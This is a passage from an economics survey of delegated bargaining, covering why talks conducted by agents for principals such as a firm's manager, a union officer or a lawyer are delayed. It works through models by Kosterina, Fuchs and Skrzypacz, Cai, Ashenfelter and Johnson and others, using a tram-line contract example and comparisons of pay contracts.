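Let V(θ) be what the city expects to gain after the director has sent the manager, when costs below θ have been ruled out. F(θ) is the original probability that the cost is below θ, and f(θ) is its density. Since the city must be equally content to speed up or slow down, Kosterina derives the equation

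(1 − F(θ))V′(θ) − f(θ)V(θ) + f(θ)(1 − k(θ)) = 0.

The first two terms together are the rate of change of (1 − F(θ))V(θ), so we can integrate the equation directly. The integration starts from the end of the screening, at a cut-off of 0.5. There the director takes over and in effect pays the city 1 − 0.65 = 0.35, so V(0.5) is 0.35.

Working backwards to the beginning gives the city an expected gain of 0.522. The manager's cost is above 0.5 with probability 0.375, and these cases contribute 0.375 × 0.35 = 0.131. The cost is below 0.5 with probability 0.625. The offers accepted in these cases average 0.375, so the city keeps 0.625 on average, which contributes 0.625 × 0.625 = 0.391.

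This is exactly what the city would get from an immediate deal with the director. That is a problem because of Kosterina's formula for the takeover rate,

π = rV / (1 − E[k] − V),

where E[k] is the firm's average cost over the values of c that are still possible. The denominator is what the city would gain if the director turned up now instead of the manager. With E[k] at 0.478 and V at 0.522, it is zero. No finite takeover rate can make the city willing to wait.

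The problem arises for any cost function and any distribution, because integrating the same equation from the same end condition always gives V(θ) = 1 − E[k(c) | c ≥ θ], which makes the denominator zero throughout the screening. The slight kink at 0.5 in this example's cost function does not cause it.

In these equilibria, the manager's answer depends only on the current offer, not on how quickly the city reached it. The city could therefore go through the offers from 0.25 to 0.5 in small steps in a single afternoon. Managers would accept the same offers as before, and the director would take over at the end on the same terms. The city would collect the same payments with almost no loss from delay, so it would not spread the offers over months. But managers who foresaw this would refuse the early offers, and the equilibrium would no longer hold.

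The hope of meeting the director could persuade the city to go slowly only if the city expected to earn more from her than from the manager, because a later payoff is worth less. But she accepts the average of k over the remaining costs, and he accepts k at each cost in turn, so on average the city pays the same to both. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the city's offers to the manager were higher than k(θ) on average. The firm would then gain by sending him, and the director would no longer be willing to choose at random.

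The draft's appendix gives the city's equation with the signs of two terms reversed. Using that version does not make the result hold, because the city's expected gain at the start of the example would be about −0.04, although it can always secure 0 by refusing to deal. The main text's version follows from the city's problem, and a later proof in the appendix uses it.

The immediate-agreement equilibria do not depend on this equation, so they and the failure of the Coase price still stand. Some delay may also survive in equilibria that Kosterina excludes. She notes that the city might make the manager no acceptable offers and wait for the director, because it expects that doing anything else would lead to a worse equilibrium for it. She excludes such cases because another equilibrium would leave somebody better off and nobody worse off. That is a reasonable way to choose between equilibria,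 though real negotiators sometimes get stuck in ones that suit nobody.

### Takeovers that the principal does not choose

Waiting can benefit the city if the takeover does not depend on the director being indifferent. Her company may have a rule that sends old disputes to the board, a new chief executive may want to handle large contracts in person, or the manager may fall ill. The city can hope for such events even though the director would rather leave her manager in charge.

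Fuchs and Skrzypacz (2010) analysed a similar kind of waiting in *Bargaining with Arrival of New Traders*. In their main example, a seller bargains with one buyer, knowing that another may arrive. The buyer's valuation is private, and the Coase conjecture would apply if no other buyer could arrive. The possible arrival makes the price fall slowly even when rounds are very short.

The price each buyer pays must equal what the seller would expect to earn from still having that buyer when the newcomer arrives, discounted for the wait. If buyers were willing to pay more, she would cut prices quickly to collect the money sooner, but buyers would anticipate this and refuse to pay so much. If they were willing to pay only less, she would stop selling and wait for the newcomer, but a buyer who expected no sale until then would be willing to pay more. The speed of the price cuts adjusts until the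 two amounts are equal.

In the tram line example, the takeover corresponds to the newcomer's arrival. The variant below is derived from Fuchs and Skrzypacz's formulas but appears in neither paper. The takeover is final and comes at rate λ per month, whatever happens in the talks. All costs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the firm's cost equals the manager's, so k = c. As before, a bypassed manager gets nothing.

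After a takeover, the city pays the director the average remaining cost and keeps all the rest. A payment of 1 at the moment of takeover is worth λ/(λ + r) today. If the manager's cost is θ, the city can look forward to 1 − θ at the takeover, so it is willing to settle with him now for a gain of λ(1 − θ)/(λ + r). Its offer is therefore

1 − λ(1 − θ)/(λ + r).

This always exceeds θ by r(1 − θ)/(λ + r), so the manager gains by accepting, and the firm gains the same amount.

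The manager's patience determines how fast the offers rise. By waiting, he loses interest at rate r and risks losing his whole gain at rate λ, for a combined loss of r(1 − θ) a month. The offer rises by λ/(λ + r) for each unit by which θ rises. For the rise in the offer to offset his loss, θ must increase by r(r + λ)(1 − θ)/λ a month. Because the remaining costs are spread evenly between θ and 1, the manager agrees at a constant rate of r(r + λ)/λ.

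Agreement can come either from him or from a takeover, so the two rates add up. The mean time to agreement is

1/(λ + r + r²/λ).

When the discount rate and the takeover rate are both 1 per cent a month, the city opens at 0.5. In the first month, about 2 per cent of managers agree and about 1 per cent are removed from the bargaining. Agreement takes 33 months on average. Without a takeover, a manager with a cost of 0.5 holds out for about 35 months and one with a cost of 0.9 for about 115.

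| Takeover rate per month | Opening offer | Mean time to agreement | Deals signed by the manager | City's gain | Firm's gain | Lost to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 1 month | over 99.9% | 0.005 | 0.493 | 0.002 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 33 months | 67% | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 20% | 0.05 | 4.8 months | 5% | 0.476 | 0.002 | 0.022 |

Delay is short when takeovers are very rare, because the city has little to wait for and offers the manager nearly everything. It is also short when takeovers are frequent, but then the director usually signs the deal. Delay is longest when the takeover rate equals the discount rate r. The mean delay is then 1/(3r), or about three months at the discount factor of 0.9 a month used earlier for the tram line.

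The firm loses more through the price than through the delay. With no chance of a takeover, it would gain the full 0.5 on average. A takeover rate of 1 per cent cuts that gain by two-thirds, even though the expected wait for a takeover is more than eight years. Of the 0.333 that the firm loses, 0.25 goes to the city and 0.083 is lost to delay.

This also explains why the takeover has to come from outside. The city always offers the manager more than the firm's cost, so a director who was free to choose would never replace him. The delay arises because she cannot rule out interference, whether by herself or by somebody else.

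Gradual screening also requires that the takeover be worth more to the city when the firm's cost is low. Fuchs and Skrzypacz show that if the seller's payoff from the newcomer does not depend on the first buyer's valuation, that buyer trades either immediately or not until the newcomer arrives. In the tram case, this would happen if a takeover always led to the same price, for example because the contract set a fixed sum for disputes that reach the board.

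Their result applies to stationary equilibria, in which the seller's price depends only on which buyers remain, provided that no large group buys at the same moment when rounds are very short. They leave open whether other stationary equilibria exist. In the equilibria they cover, the prices and the time at which each type trades do not depend on how likely each valuation is, as long as the payoffs from the arrival do not depend on it either. In the tram line example, if high costs were more common, a manager with a cost of 0.5 would still hold out for 35 months, but the average delay would be longer because managers with high costs hold out longer.

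The manager's fear of being bypassed speeds up agreement in this variant. If he were instead perfectly loyal, he would value a deal signed by the director as much as one he signs himself. When the firm's cost is low, he would then gain from a takeover, because the city will pay her the average remaining cost, and so he would be in less of a hurry to agree. With both rates at 1 per cent, the same method gives a rate of agreement of 1 per cent a month instead of 2, and the mean time rises from 33 months to 50. This conflicts with Kosterina's conclusion that public-minded diplomats shorten the talks.

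But a loyal manager would probably show the survey to the director before she met the city. If he did, the city would face an informed bargainer whichever of them came. It would gain nothing by waiting for her, and the two sides would again agree quickly, as the Coase conjecture predicts. The delay in this variant therefore comes from the chance that someone who knows less than the manager will take his place.

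## Delegates who delay to satisfy their constituency

A principal can slow the talks without threatening to take them over. Union members and voters seldom bargain in person, but they decide whether their delegate keeps his post, and they often cannot tell a good settlement from a poor one. A union officer who signs on the first day may have won the best terms available, yet the members may think he is weak or corrupt. He can avoid that suspicion by holding out, but this prolongs the dispute by weeks even though he already knows what the final terms will be.

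### Holding out to keep the job

*Bargaining on Behalf of a Constituency* (Cai, 2000) models this problem in two phases. A group elects a representative to bargain with an opponent, and after the first phase it either keeps or replaces him, according to a review of the article on the MaRDI portal. The representative knows his own cost of bargaining, meaning how burdensome he finds the talks, but the group does not. He knows no more than the group does about its reservation value. The group prefers a representative with a low cost because he can press harder for a good deal.

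An invented example shows how this can cause delay. A union officer and an employer both know that the employer will pay a 6 per cent rise this year and no more, but the members do not. Each week of talks lowers a tough officer's payoff by 1 and a weary officer's by 3, and staying in office adds 12 to either officer's payoff. The members want a tough officer for the next contract, when more will be at stake. They believe that 40 per cent of serving officers and 50 per cent of challengers are tough.

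If every officer signed at once, the members would learn nothing about their own officer and would vote for the challenger. A weary officer would hold out for up to four weeks to save his job, because a four-week delay lowers his payoff by 12, which is what the job is worth to him. The same delay lowers a tough officer's payoff by only 4, so he can show that he is tough by waiting that long. The weary officer therefore signs on the first day and loses his post, while the tough officer signs four weeks later, for the same 6 per cent, and keeps his.

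Here, neither the officer nor the employer has information that the other lacks, so the agency problem alone causes the delay, as Cai concludes it can.

The four-week delay does not raise this year's pay, but it raises the chance that a tough officer will negotiate the next contract to 70 per cent, from 50 per cent if the members always elected the challenger. The delay averages 1.6 weeks, so the members gain only if they would accept more than eight weeks of dispute to have a tough officer. A one-term limit would end the stalling, because no officer could save his job by waiting.

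The example depends on members leaning towards the challenger. If they thought serving officers were just as good, all officers could sign at once and stay in office. According to the review, Cai's game also has a continuum of equilibria, and he chooses between them using a strong refinement, a rule for discarding the less plausible ones. The equilibria most likely to be played involve considerable delay. A similar argument selects the four-week wait in the union example. Only a tough officer could gain by holding out longer, so the members should trust anyone who does.

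The earlier problem with signalling by waiting was that the opponent, once convinced, would want to settle early. Here the employer has wanted to settle all along, and a telephone call from it would not end the wait, because the officer is waiting to impress his own members. The members could end it early, since after the first day they know he is tough and would like to tell him to sign. But if officers expected that message, a weary officer would also hold out for a day, and one day's wait would no longer prove toughness. A union of thousands that votes on fixed dates cannot easily send the message, so a long wait is more believable here than between two people bargaining for themselves.

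### Does the delay survive frequent offers?

Kosterina disagrees that models like Cai's explain real delay. She writes that in all earlier papers on delegated bargaining, including Cai's, agreement becomes immediate as offers become arbitrarily frequent. In his abstract, Cai claims severe delay but does not mention the time between offers.

Both claims can hold in the union example, depending on whether the officer's cost builds up with time or with each offer he refuses. If it builds up by the week, a tough officer waits four weeks, however many offers the employer makes in the meantime. If it builds up with each refusal, he has to refuse four offers, which takes four weeks when offers come weekly and four days when they come daily. In that case, the delay vanishes as offers become more frequent.

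Cai applies his model to the United Auto Workers strike of 1945–46. A few quick refusals could not explain a strike that ran from one year into the next, so he evidently means substantial delay in calendar time. This supports taking his conclusion literally, but it does not prove that his formal result still holds when offers are very frequent.

### Aggression that the delegate expects to fail

Hwang (2025), in *Bargaining on Behalf of Others and How to Fix It*, has a different objection to Cai's account. The signal works in practice only if union leaders who call a strike and gain nothing are better at getting good deals than leaders who avoid the strike, and the members know this. Members might just as easily conclude that a leader who called such a strike is a poor negotiator.

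In Hwang's own model, each side has a principal and replaceable delegates, and the model relies on delegates knowing more about the opponent than their principals do. The delegate who makes the offers receives a hint about whether the other delegate finds bargaining costly, but his principal does not. If the hint suggests a tough opponent, a modest demand may be best. But a delegate who dreads long talks would make the same demand, and the principal dismisses delegates who seem unaggressive. The delegate may therefore make a hard demand that he expects the other side to refuse. Each contract allows only two offers, so a refusal leads to either a later deal or no deal on that contract.

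In other equilibria of the same model, the principal never replaces anyone and the delegate acts on what he knows. Fear of dismissal can therefore cause delay in the model, but it does not always do so. Hwang's main example is political gridlock, such as the 35-day US government shutdown that began in 2018. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the shutdown cost about $3 billion in lost output.

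His remedy is to make each day of bargaining more burdensome. Politicians could negotiate in isolation under arduous conditions until they agreed. In labour disputes, work would continue, but for each day without a contract the workers would pay a tax equal to their wages and the firm a tax equal to the profit it would have lost in a strike. He notes an objection in earlier work that this lost profit is hard to estimate.

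In the union example, doubling the officers' weekly costs to 2 and 6 cuts the tough officer's wait from four weeks to two. His total cost of proving he is tough is still 4, but the members and the employer lose only half as much time. The increase has to fall on the officer, because a tax on only the members and the employer would leave him waiting the full four weeks.

### Union leaders and falling expectations

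Cai's representative delays to prove something about himself. In the account of strikes by Ashenfelter and Johnson, leaders delay until the members have lowered their expectations. The smallest wage rise that the members will accept after a strike of S weeks is

y(S) = y\* + (y₀ − y\*)e^(−τS).

Here y₀ is what they demand when the old contract runs out, y\* is the level below which they would not go even after an endless strike, and τ is the speed at which the strike wears their demand down. Suppose that the demand starts at 10 per cent and falls towards 2 per cent at a rate of 0.05 a week. A firm that will pay 6 per cent can settle when

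2 + 8e^(−0.05S) = 6,

which gives S of about 13.9 weeks.

In the full model, the firm knows how the demand will fall and chooses the length of strike that suits it best, so the 6 per cent is a result of its choice rather than a fixed ceiling. Suppose its revenue is 206 a week, its wage bill at the old rate is 100, and it discounts the future at 0.2 per cent a week, or about 10 per cent a year. After 13.9 weeks, another week of strike would cost it 100, which is its revenue less wages at the 6 per cent rise. The extra week would lower the members' demand by about 0.2 percentage points and save the firm 0.2 a week for ever. That saving is also worth 100, so the firm has no reason to prolong the strike. At the start, a week of strike costs 96 and brings a saving worth about 200, so the firm gains by holding out.

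If the firm took in more than 310 a week, a strike would cost it too much from the first day, so it would sign at 10 per cent. The model therefore predicts fewer strikes where profits are high relative to the wage bill.

The numbers depend heavily on how long the wage lasts. Ashenfelter and Johnson assume, for simplicity, that the parties negotiate only once. If the saving lasted only for one three-year contract, the first week of strike would bring the firm about 54 instead of 200, and the firm would sign at 10 per cent without a strike. Real situations probably fall between these two cases, because one contract's wage is usually the starting point for the next.

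In these equations, a union without leaders would strike for just as long if its members' demand fell along the same curve. The leaders' interests explain why they do not sign for 6 per cent on the first day, when they already know that the members will eventually accept it.

### Two kinds of ignorance

Unlike the tram director, the union members know their own side's limit and are mistaken only about what management will pay. Sitting in on the talks would therefore help them more than it helps her, because they could judge how firmly management refused.

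Union leaders could in principle end the delay by telling the members the truth, but a leader controlled by management would tell them the same thing. A fourteen-week strike without wages is more convincing, because management would be unlikely to endure a long strike just to support a friendly leader's story.

This account still has to explain why the two sides do not settle on the same terms without a strike, a puzzle known as the Hicks paradox after the economist John Hicks. In the example, the members give up nearly 14 weeks of pay for a rise that the firm would have granted on the first day, so they must fail to foresee how the strike will change their own minds. Ashenfelter and Johnson describe the falling curve as a learning process, but they do not derive it from the members' beliefs about the firm. If the members asked why the firm was resisting, the theory would become one about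 the employer's secret limit, and screening could then produce a falling demand too.

### What the strike figures show

Ashenfelter and Johnson tested their account on quarterly counts of new strikes in the United States from 1952 to mid-1967, which averaged about 980. A fall of one percentage point in unemployment was associated with about 123 more strikes a quarter, and a lasting fall of one percentage point in real wage growth with about 62 more. Both results fit the theory, since workers who can easily find other jobs, or whose wages have been lagging, should start with higher demands. Profits made no measurable difference, which is also consistent with the theory because high profits make the firm more willing to pay but also lead union members to ask for more.

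The most direct evidence about the leaders is the effect of the Landrum-Griffin Act of 1959, a law meant to make unions more democratic. If leaders strike to satisfy their members, a law that strengthens the members should lead to more strikes. There were about 88 more strikes a quarter after the Act, a rise of roughly 9 per cent. But this estimate compares the periods before and after the Act, so it would include the effect of any other lasting change around 1960. Ashenfelter and Johnson allowed for one such change, the government's wage guideposts, and the estimate stayed much the same.

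They also cite people close to the talks. After its 1967 strike, the Ford Motor Company told its shareholders it believed the union's leaders had concluded that they could not reach a realistic settlement and get it ratified without a strike. William Simkin, who directed the federal mediation service, thought that a strike might be necessary when members were more militant than responsible leaders. Members rejected the contract in 8.7 per cent of the cases his service handled in the 1964 fiscal year and 14.2 per cent in 1967. Ford had an interest in blaming union politics, but the rejections show that leaders had good reason to fear a vote.

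None of this isolates the role of the delegate. Workers with other jobs available can afford a longer strike no matter who bargains for them. Ashenfelter and Johnson also lacked a full count of expiring contracts, so they assumed the number was the same every year, and they did not observe how members' demands fell during strikes. A 1980 study by John Kennan, which Hwang cites, found that more expensive strikes are more likely to end early. This is consistent with the firm's calculation above, but also with almost any theory in which the parties try to avoid losing money.

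Some labour disputes do not fit this account. In the United States, employees can keep working on the old terms while talks continue after a contract expires. They lose no pay during such a holdout, so they do not experience the shock that is supposed to lower their expectations. An officer could still drag out the talks to prove his toughness, as in Cai's model.

From the 1980s, economists turned to private information instead. The survey *Why Are There Strikes?* also describes a more recent explanation, that a strike can change the future strategic positions of the union and the firm. That would give both sides a reason to fight even if the union's leaders and members wanted the same thing.

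### Open and closed doors

Delegates also care about appearing skilled. Fingleton and Raith (2005), in *Career Concerns of Bargainers*, study a buyer and a seller who each send a delegate. Skilled delegates are better at finding out the other side's limit, and the principals know neither that limit nor how skilled their own delegate is. Unskilled delegates sometimes bid aggressively to appear skilled. They do this more, and the outcome is less efficient, when the principals can watch the whole negotiation than when they see only its result.

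An invented example with a single bid shows why watching a delegate can do harm. A good is worth 100 to a buyer, and the seller's limit is equally likely to be 40, 60 or 120. Half of all buyers' delegates are skilled and know the seller's limit. An unskilled delegate serves his principal best by bidding 60, which has an expected gain of 26.7, compared with 20 for a bid of 40. But a skilled delegate pays 60 only when the seller's limit is 60, so a delegate who always bids 60 will tend to look unskilled.

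Suppose a delegate values a gain of 20 for his principal as much as a ten-percentage-point rise in the probability she assigns to his being skilled. If she sees only the result, there is an equilibrium in which unskilled delegates bid 40 about 48 per cent of the time, and 12 per cent of worthwhile deals fall through. If she also sees the bid, unskilled delegates bid 40 about 73 per cent of the time, and 18 per cent of worthwhile deals fall through.

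The difference comes from what the principal learns when a bid fails. If the seller rejects 60, a principal who saw the bid knows that her delegate is unskilled, because a skilled delegate bids 60 only when he is sure the seller will accept. If the seller rejects 40, the delegate may be skilled and have bid low for show, knowing that no deal was possible. Behind closed doors, the principal cannot tell a rejected 60 from a rejected 40, so an unskilled delegate risks less by making the sensible bid of 60.

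When delegates can bid only once, posturing makes some negotiations break down. If they could bid again, some of the lost deals would instead be reached late. In an earlier working paper, *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, Fingleton and Raith describe the harm from posturing as a higher probability of delay or disagreement.

Open-door negotiations can make the opponent less likely to reject offers. *Open- versus closed-door negotiations* (Perry and Samuelson, 1994) compares a constituency that only votes on the final agreement with one that can also break off the talks after seeing the opponent reject an offer. In the second case, the opponent may learn something from the constituency's decision to continue, which makes rejecting an offer more attractive. But rejection also risks ending the talks, and Perry and Samuelson find that this risk matters more. The delegate asks for more because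 it knows the opponent is less likely to refuse.

In both models, delegates bargain harder when their constituency can observe the negotiations. Fingleton and Raith's delegates do so to protect their reputations, which causes some worthwhile deals to fail. In Perry and Samuelson's model, the opponent fears that the constituency will walk out, so publicity should mainly improve the constituency's terms and may even bring agreement sooner. A constituency considering open negotiations would need to know whether it can credibly walk out or can only judge its delegate's performance.

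### Agreements that need a vote

Many constituencies keep the right to approve the final deal. *Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power* (Haller and Holden, 1997) shows that a group can win a larger share by requiring a supermajority, because the opponent then has to satisfy more of the group's members. This rule affects the opponent much like the minimum price that the seller sets in Cai and Cont's model. It carries a similar risk, because a minority may block a deal that would have benefited the group.

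This risk arises when the bargainers cannot be sure how the vote will go. As Kosterina describes the model, the members' payoff without a deal becomes known only after the bargainers present the agreement for ratification. In another invented example, the members' limits are spread evenly between payments of 10 and 50 each. After the bargainers agree but before the vote, news raises or lowers every limit by 5, with equal probability. The opponent, to whom the deal is worth 60 per member, makes one offer.

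| Votes needed | Offer | Chance of approval | Members' average gain | Opponent's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 35 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| Two thirds | 41.7 | 1 | 11.7 | 18.3 |
| Nine tenths | 41 | 0.5 | 8 | 9.5 |

With a simple majority or a two-thirds rule, the opponent pays enough to win the vote whatever the news. With a nine-tenths rule, it would have to offer 51 to be certain of winning, which would leave it only 9. It does slightly better by offering 41, which passes only if the limits fall. If they rise, the vote fails even though 65 per cent of the members would still gain from the deal. The nine-tenths rule therefore leads to breakdown half the time and leaves the members worse off than the two-thirds rule, which changes only the terms.

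Delay arises if the two sides can bargain again after a lost vote. Suppose that a second vote takes one round, with a discount factor of 0.9, and that the members judge each offer without hoping for a better one. The opponent then starts with the lower offer under all three rules, because it loses so little if the first vote fails. Half of the first votes fail, and in those cases the deal comes a round late. Allowing a second vote removes the breakdown under the nine-tenths rule but introduces delay under the two milder rules.

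In Sethi and Yoo's *Group bargaining*, two groups divide a fixed surplus. The paper also finds that a group's share rises with the majority it requires and does not depend on the group's size. A higher threshold reduces inequality within the group. These results concern how the surplus is divided, not how long the talks take. According to a summary published by Yoo's employer, delegation lowers the group's expected gain in this model.

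In *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group*, Anesi and Buisseret (2023) put the group on the uninformed side. Its members jointly make repeated offers to an opponent with private information, as the city does in the tram line example. A single buyer like the city raises its offer after each refusal because it cannot commit to holding it. A group has to agree on the higher offer first. A divided group may be unable to do so, and would then have the commitment that the city lacked. In that case, breakdown would be a greater danger than delay, because an opponent with a tight limit would wait in vain for a better offer.

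## Paying the delegate: fees, bonuses and shares

Voters and union members reward a delegate by keeping him in office, but a company can write him a contract. The tram firm's director wants one that makes her manager accept every payment above the firm's limit and refuse every payment below it. She can tie his pay to the payment x and the date of the deal, because she sees both, but not to the cost c, which only he knows when he signs.

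### Pay that ignores the cost

Suppose the principal gives her delegate 5 per cent of whatever the city pays. A contract for 50 then earns him 2.5, whether the firm gains 30 on solid ground or loses 10 on soft ground. If he expects no better offer, he will sign for any payment. A city that makes all the offers and knows how the firm pays him will therefore offer next to nothing, and he will sign on the first day. This avoids delay, but the firm loses almost 20 on solid ground or almost 60 on soft ground.

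A different formula does not solve the problem. Let P(x, t) be the manager's pay if he signs for x in round t. P does not depend on the cost, so if signing is the better choice for him on firm ground, it is also better on soft ground. The director can influence how high a payment the manager holds out for, but the manager will hold out for the same payment whatever the survey result. Suppose the city makes a final offer of 30, and the cost is low with probability 0.8, as before. Always signing gains the firm 2 on average, and always refusing gains it nothing. If the manager used his knowledge and signed only on firm ground, the firm would gain 8 on average.

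A flat salary gives the delegate no financial reason to prefer either answer, so he may do what is best for the firm out of loyalty. But even a slight personal interest in the contract or dislike of the work is enough to determine his answer.

The director can make the manager's pay depend on the cost if she waits until the firm has built the line and recorded the cost in its accounts. A manager with a share in the profit x − c then loses money on a bad contract, even though nobody else knew it was bad when he signed. Kosterina, who otherwise takes the delegate's pay as given, remarks that a company may bargain better through employees who are also shareholders.

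### A fee for every round of talks

Let the manager have a 5 per cent share in x − c. With that alone, he would accept exactly the payments that benefit the firm. Now suppose he also earns a fee w for each round that ends without a deal, like an outside negotiator on a monthly retainer. If he refuses for ever, the fees are worth w + 0.9w + 0.81w and so on, which adds up to w/0.1. He signs only if his share of the profit is worth at least as much:

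x ≥ c + w/(0.05 × 0.1).

A fee of 0.1 is small next to an expected gain of 72, but it makes endless talks worth 1 to the manager. Because he gets only a twentieth of the profit, the profit has to reach 20 before signing is worth as much to him. He therefore demands 40 on firm ground and 80 on soft ground. With a fee of 0.25, he demands 50 more than the cost, or 70 on firm ground and 110 on soft ground. The line is worth less than 110 to the city, so the firm never gets a contract on soft ground, and he collects fees for as long as the director lets the talks continue. The highest fee that leaves room for a deal on soft ground is 0.2.

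Higher demands do not always mean longer talks. If he signs for x after t rounds and the fee is 0.1, his fees and his share are together worth

1 + 0.9^t × 0.05 × (x − c − 20).

He cannot change the 1, so he behaves exactly like a loyal manager whose firm has costs of 40 and 80. The Coase conjecture applies to him too. If the firm pays the fee by the month and rounds are very short, the city opens just below 80 instead of just below 60, and the two sides still settle almost at once.

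With monthly rounds, the fee slows the talks. The city makes up to four offers, of 69.2, 72.4, 76 and 80, compared with three to a loyal manager, and the expected loss from delay rises from 3.12 to 5.02. The city haggles longer because it loses less by waiting. A deal at 80 leaves it only 20, so a month's delay costs it 2, compared with 4 for a deal at 60.

Even so, the firm's expected gain before paying its manager is 41.5, compared with 25.9 under a loyal manager. The city's expected gain falls from 43.0 to 25.4. The fee makes the manager tougher than his director would be, which is the advantage Schelling saw in using a delegate. This works only if the city knows about the fee and expects the director to stay out of the talks. If the city believed the manager was loyal, it would plan to offer 52.4, 56 and then 60, and on soft ground the manager would refuse all three.

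### A bonus for signing

The director could offset the fee with a bonus b, which the manager receives when he signs. His demand becomes

x ≥ c + (w/0.1 − b)/0.05.

With a fee of 0.1, a bonus of 1 exactly cancels the fee's effect, and the manager behaves like a loyal one. A bonus of 2 makes him accept payments 20 below the firm's limit, so on soft ground he will sign for 40. If the city makes frequent offers, it settles close to 40 whatever the survey result. The firm then gains 20 on firm ground and loses 20 on soft ground. Its average gain is 12, compared with about 32 under a loyal manager.

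The right bonus is hard to find because the delegate's share is so small that an error of 0.1 in the bonus moves his demand by 2. The right bonus also depends on his private motives. If having the contract on his record is worth 0.5 to him, he needs a bonus of only 0.5, and the director may have no way of knowing this.

A bonus alone also fails to reward the delegate for using what he knows, since he gets the same amount for a good contract as for a bad one. According to *Conditional Fees and Litigation*, a lawyer who gets a share of the judgment adjusts her effort to what she knows about the amount at stake, while a lawyer who gets a fixed reward for winning does not. The paper also cites a result by Emons that the fixed reward encourages lawyers to argue the case in the way most likely to win, even if the judgment is smaller.

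### How pay changes the credible wait

In the signalling version of the tram case, the city pays 60 at once or 80 after a wait long enough to put off a low-cost manager. For a loyal manager, this wait is 3.85 rounds. Now give him the fee of 0.1, keep the payments at 60 and 80, and let the fee continue while he stays away. A low-cost manager gains nothing by pretending if

(1 − 0.9^t) + 0.9^t × 0.05 × (80 − 20) = 0.05 × (60 − 20).

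The first term is the value of the fees he collects while waiting. The solution is 0.9^t = 1/2, so t is about 6.6 rounds. The deal is then worth 10 to the high-cost firm instead of 13.3. Even if he has no wish to stall, the high-cost firm's manager has to wait longer to distinguish himself from the low-cost manager, who now loses less by waiting.

With a fee of 0.2, no wait, however long, would show that a manager has high costs. A low-cost manager could earn as much from fees alone as from signing for 60, so he would always pretend to have high costs. The high-cost manager would not sign for 80 at this fee, because he demands 100. At a fee of 0.1, he is only just willing to accept 80. In practice, the payments of 60 and 80 would probably rise with the fee, but these figures hold them fixed to isolate the fee's effect on the wait.

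Patience has a similar effect. A salaried manager may care less than his firm does about getting the money soon. If he gets no fee and has a discount factor of 0.95, the wait must satisfy 0.95^t × 60 = 40, which gives about 7.9 rounds. The firm still discounts at 0.9, so if its cost is high, the deal is worth only 8.7 to it. A manager less patient than the firm, with a discount factor of 0.8, would need to wait only 1.8 rounds, and the deal would be worth 16.5 to the firm.

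If the director knows how patient the manager is, she can correct for his patience without knowing the cost, because she can see the date of the agreement. If his share of the profit shrinks by about 5.3 per cent with each round, a manager with a discount factor of 0.95 loses as much by waiting as one with a discount factor of 0.9 and a constant share.

### Delegates who dislike a dispute

The advantage of a delegate in a hurry also appears in work on lawsuits. Under a contingent fee, a lawyer receives a share of any award or settlement and pays the trial costs. Leshem, in *Contingent Fees, Signaling and Settlement Authority*, finds that letting such a lawyer decide on the settlement can benefit the client, despite critics' objection that he will settle for too little. The result applies when the client's side has private information about the likely award and makes a single final demand.

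In his model, the defendant infers the strength of the claim from the plaintiff's demand. The defendant deters plaintiffs from overstating their claims by rejecting higher demands more often, which sends the case to trial. A lawyer who pays all the trial costs but receives only a fraction of the award is more reluctant to go to trial than the client would be, so a smaller risk of rejection is enough to deter him from overstating the claim.

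Suppose the expected award lies between 60 and 100, and a trial costs each side 10. In the model, a plaintiff with the strongest claim settles about 14 per cent of the time if she pays her lawyer by the hour and makes the demand herself. She settles about 37 per cent of the time if the lawyer makes the demand and is paid a third of the proceeds. The demand is 110 in both cases, so the contract changes the chance of a settlement but not the amount.

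The result depends on who makes the offers. An opponent who makes them can exploit a delegate's dislike of disputes by offering him less. In a model by Rickman that Leshem summarises, an uninformed defendant makes two successive offers. A lawyer who bears the costs is more believable when he refuses the first offer, but he will also settle for less, so the client may end up better or worse off. Leshem also describes a proposal by Choi to give the lawyer a larger share after a trial than after a settlement. For example, if the expected award is 100 and a trial costs the lawyer 10, a lawyer on a flat third will settle for as little as 70. With 40 per cent after a trial and 30 per cent after a settlement, he is more willing to go to trial and will hold out for 100.

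### Limiting the fee

Firms have reasons to pay for time, even though abolishing a fee that rewards delay is the simplest remedy. *Time and Money* (1999) explains hourly billing by lawyers as a way to share risk. When nobody can predict how much work a case will need, a lawyer on a fixed fee bears the whole risk of a long one. Hourly billing moves that risk to the client, which can be worthwhile despite the extra padding of hours if the lawyer is the more risk-averse of the two. A negotiator on a fixed fee faces the same risk when the length of the talks is unknown.

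The director could instead pay the fee for only the first few rounds, or reduce it over time. The table compares these contracts with the others for the tram manager. The second column gives the lowest payments he would accept in the first round if he expected no better offer. The third column again keeps the payments fixed at 60 and 80.

| Manager's pay | Lowest payment on firm / soft ground | Credible wait in rounds |
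|---|---|---|
| 5% share only | 20 / 60 | 3.85 |
| Share and fee of 0.1 | 40 / 80 | 6.6 |
| Share and fee of 0.1 for three rounds only | 25.4 / 65.4 | 5.2 |
| Share and fee of 0.1 that halves every round | 23.6 / 63.6 | 4.7 |
| 20% share and fee of 0.1 | 25 / 65 | 4.3 |
| Share, fee of 0.1 and bonus of 1 | 20 / 60 | 3.85 |
| Share, fee of 0.1 and bonus of 2 | 0 / 40 | 2.7 |
| Share and bonus of 0.5 for signing in the first round | 10 / 50 | 1.7 |

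Under the contracts with the shortest waits, the manager will also sign deals that lose the firm money. A bonus for signing in the first round, for example, raises what a low-cost manager gives up by pretending to have high costs, so a high-cost manager can prove that his costs are high in less than two rounds. But if the city makes the offers, the same bonus lets it get the manager to sign for 50 even on soft ground.

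Caps and falling fees are safer because at worst they leave the manager demanding a little too much. They can still cause delay if the fee is large. Suppose the fee is 0.25 for three rounds, and the city knows that the ground is soft. The manager at first demands 73.55, which would leave the city 26.45. After three rounds he will sign for 60, which leaves the city 40, worth 29.16 at the start. The city therefore waits until the fees run out. Each round of waiting lowers the price by about 5 and costs the city no more than 4. Without the cap, there would have been no deal on soft ground.

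### Sharing costs as well as rewards

A larger share reduces the fee's effect on the manager's demand. With a 20 per cent share, a fee of 0.1 raises his demand by 5 instead of 20. If he bought the whole project from the firm and kept all of x − c, the same fee would raise his demand by only 1. But he would need the money to buy the project, and would bear the risk of soft ground if he bought before reading the survey.

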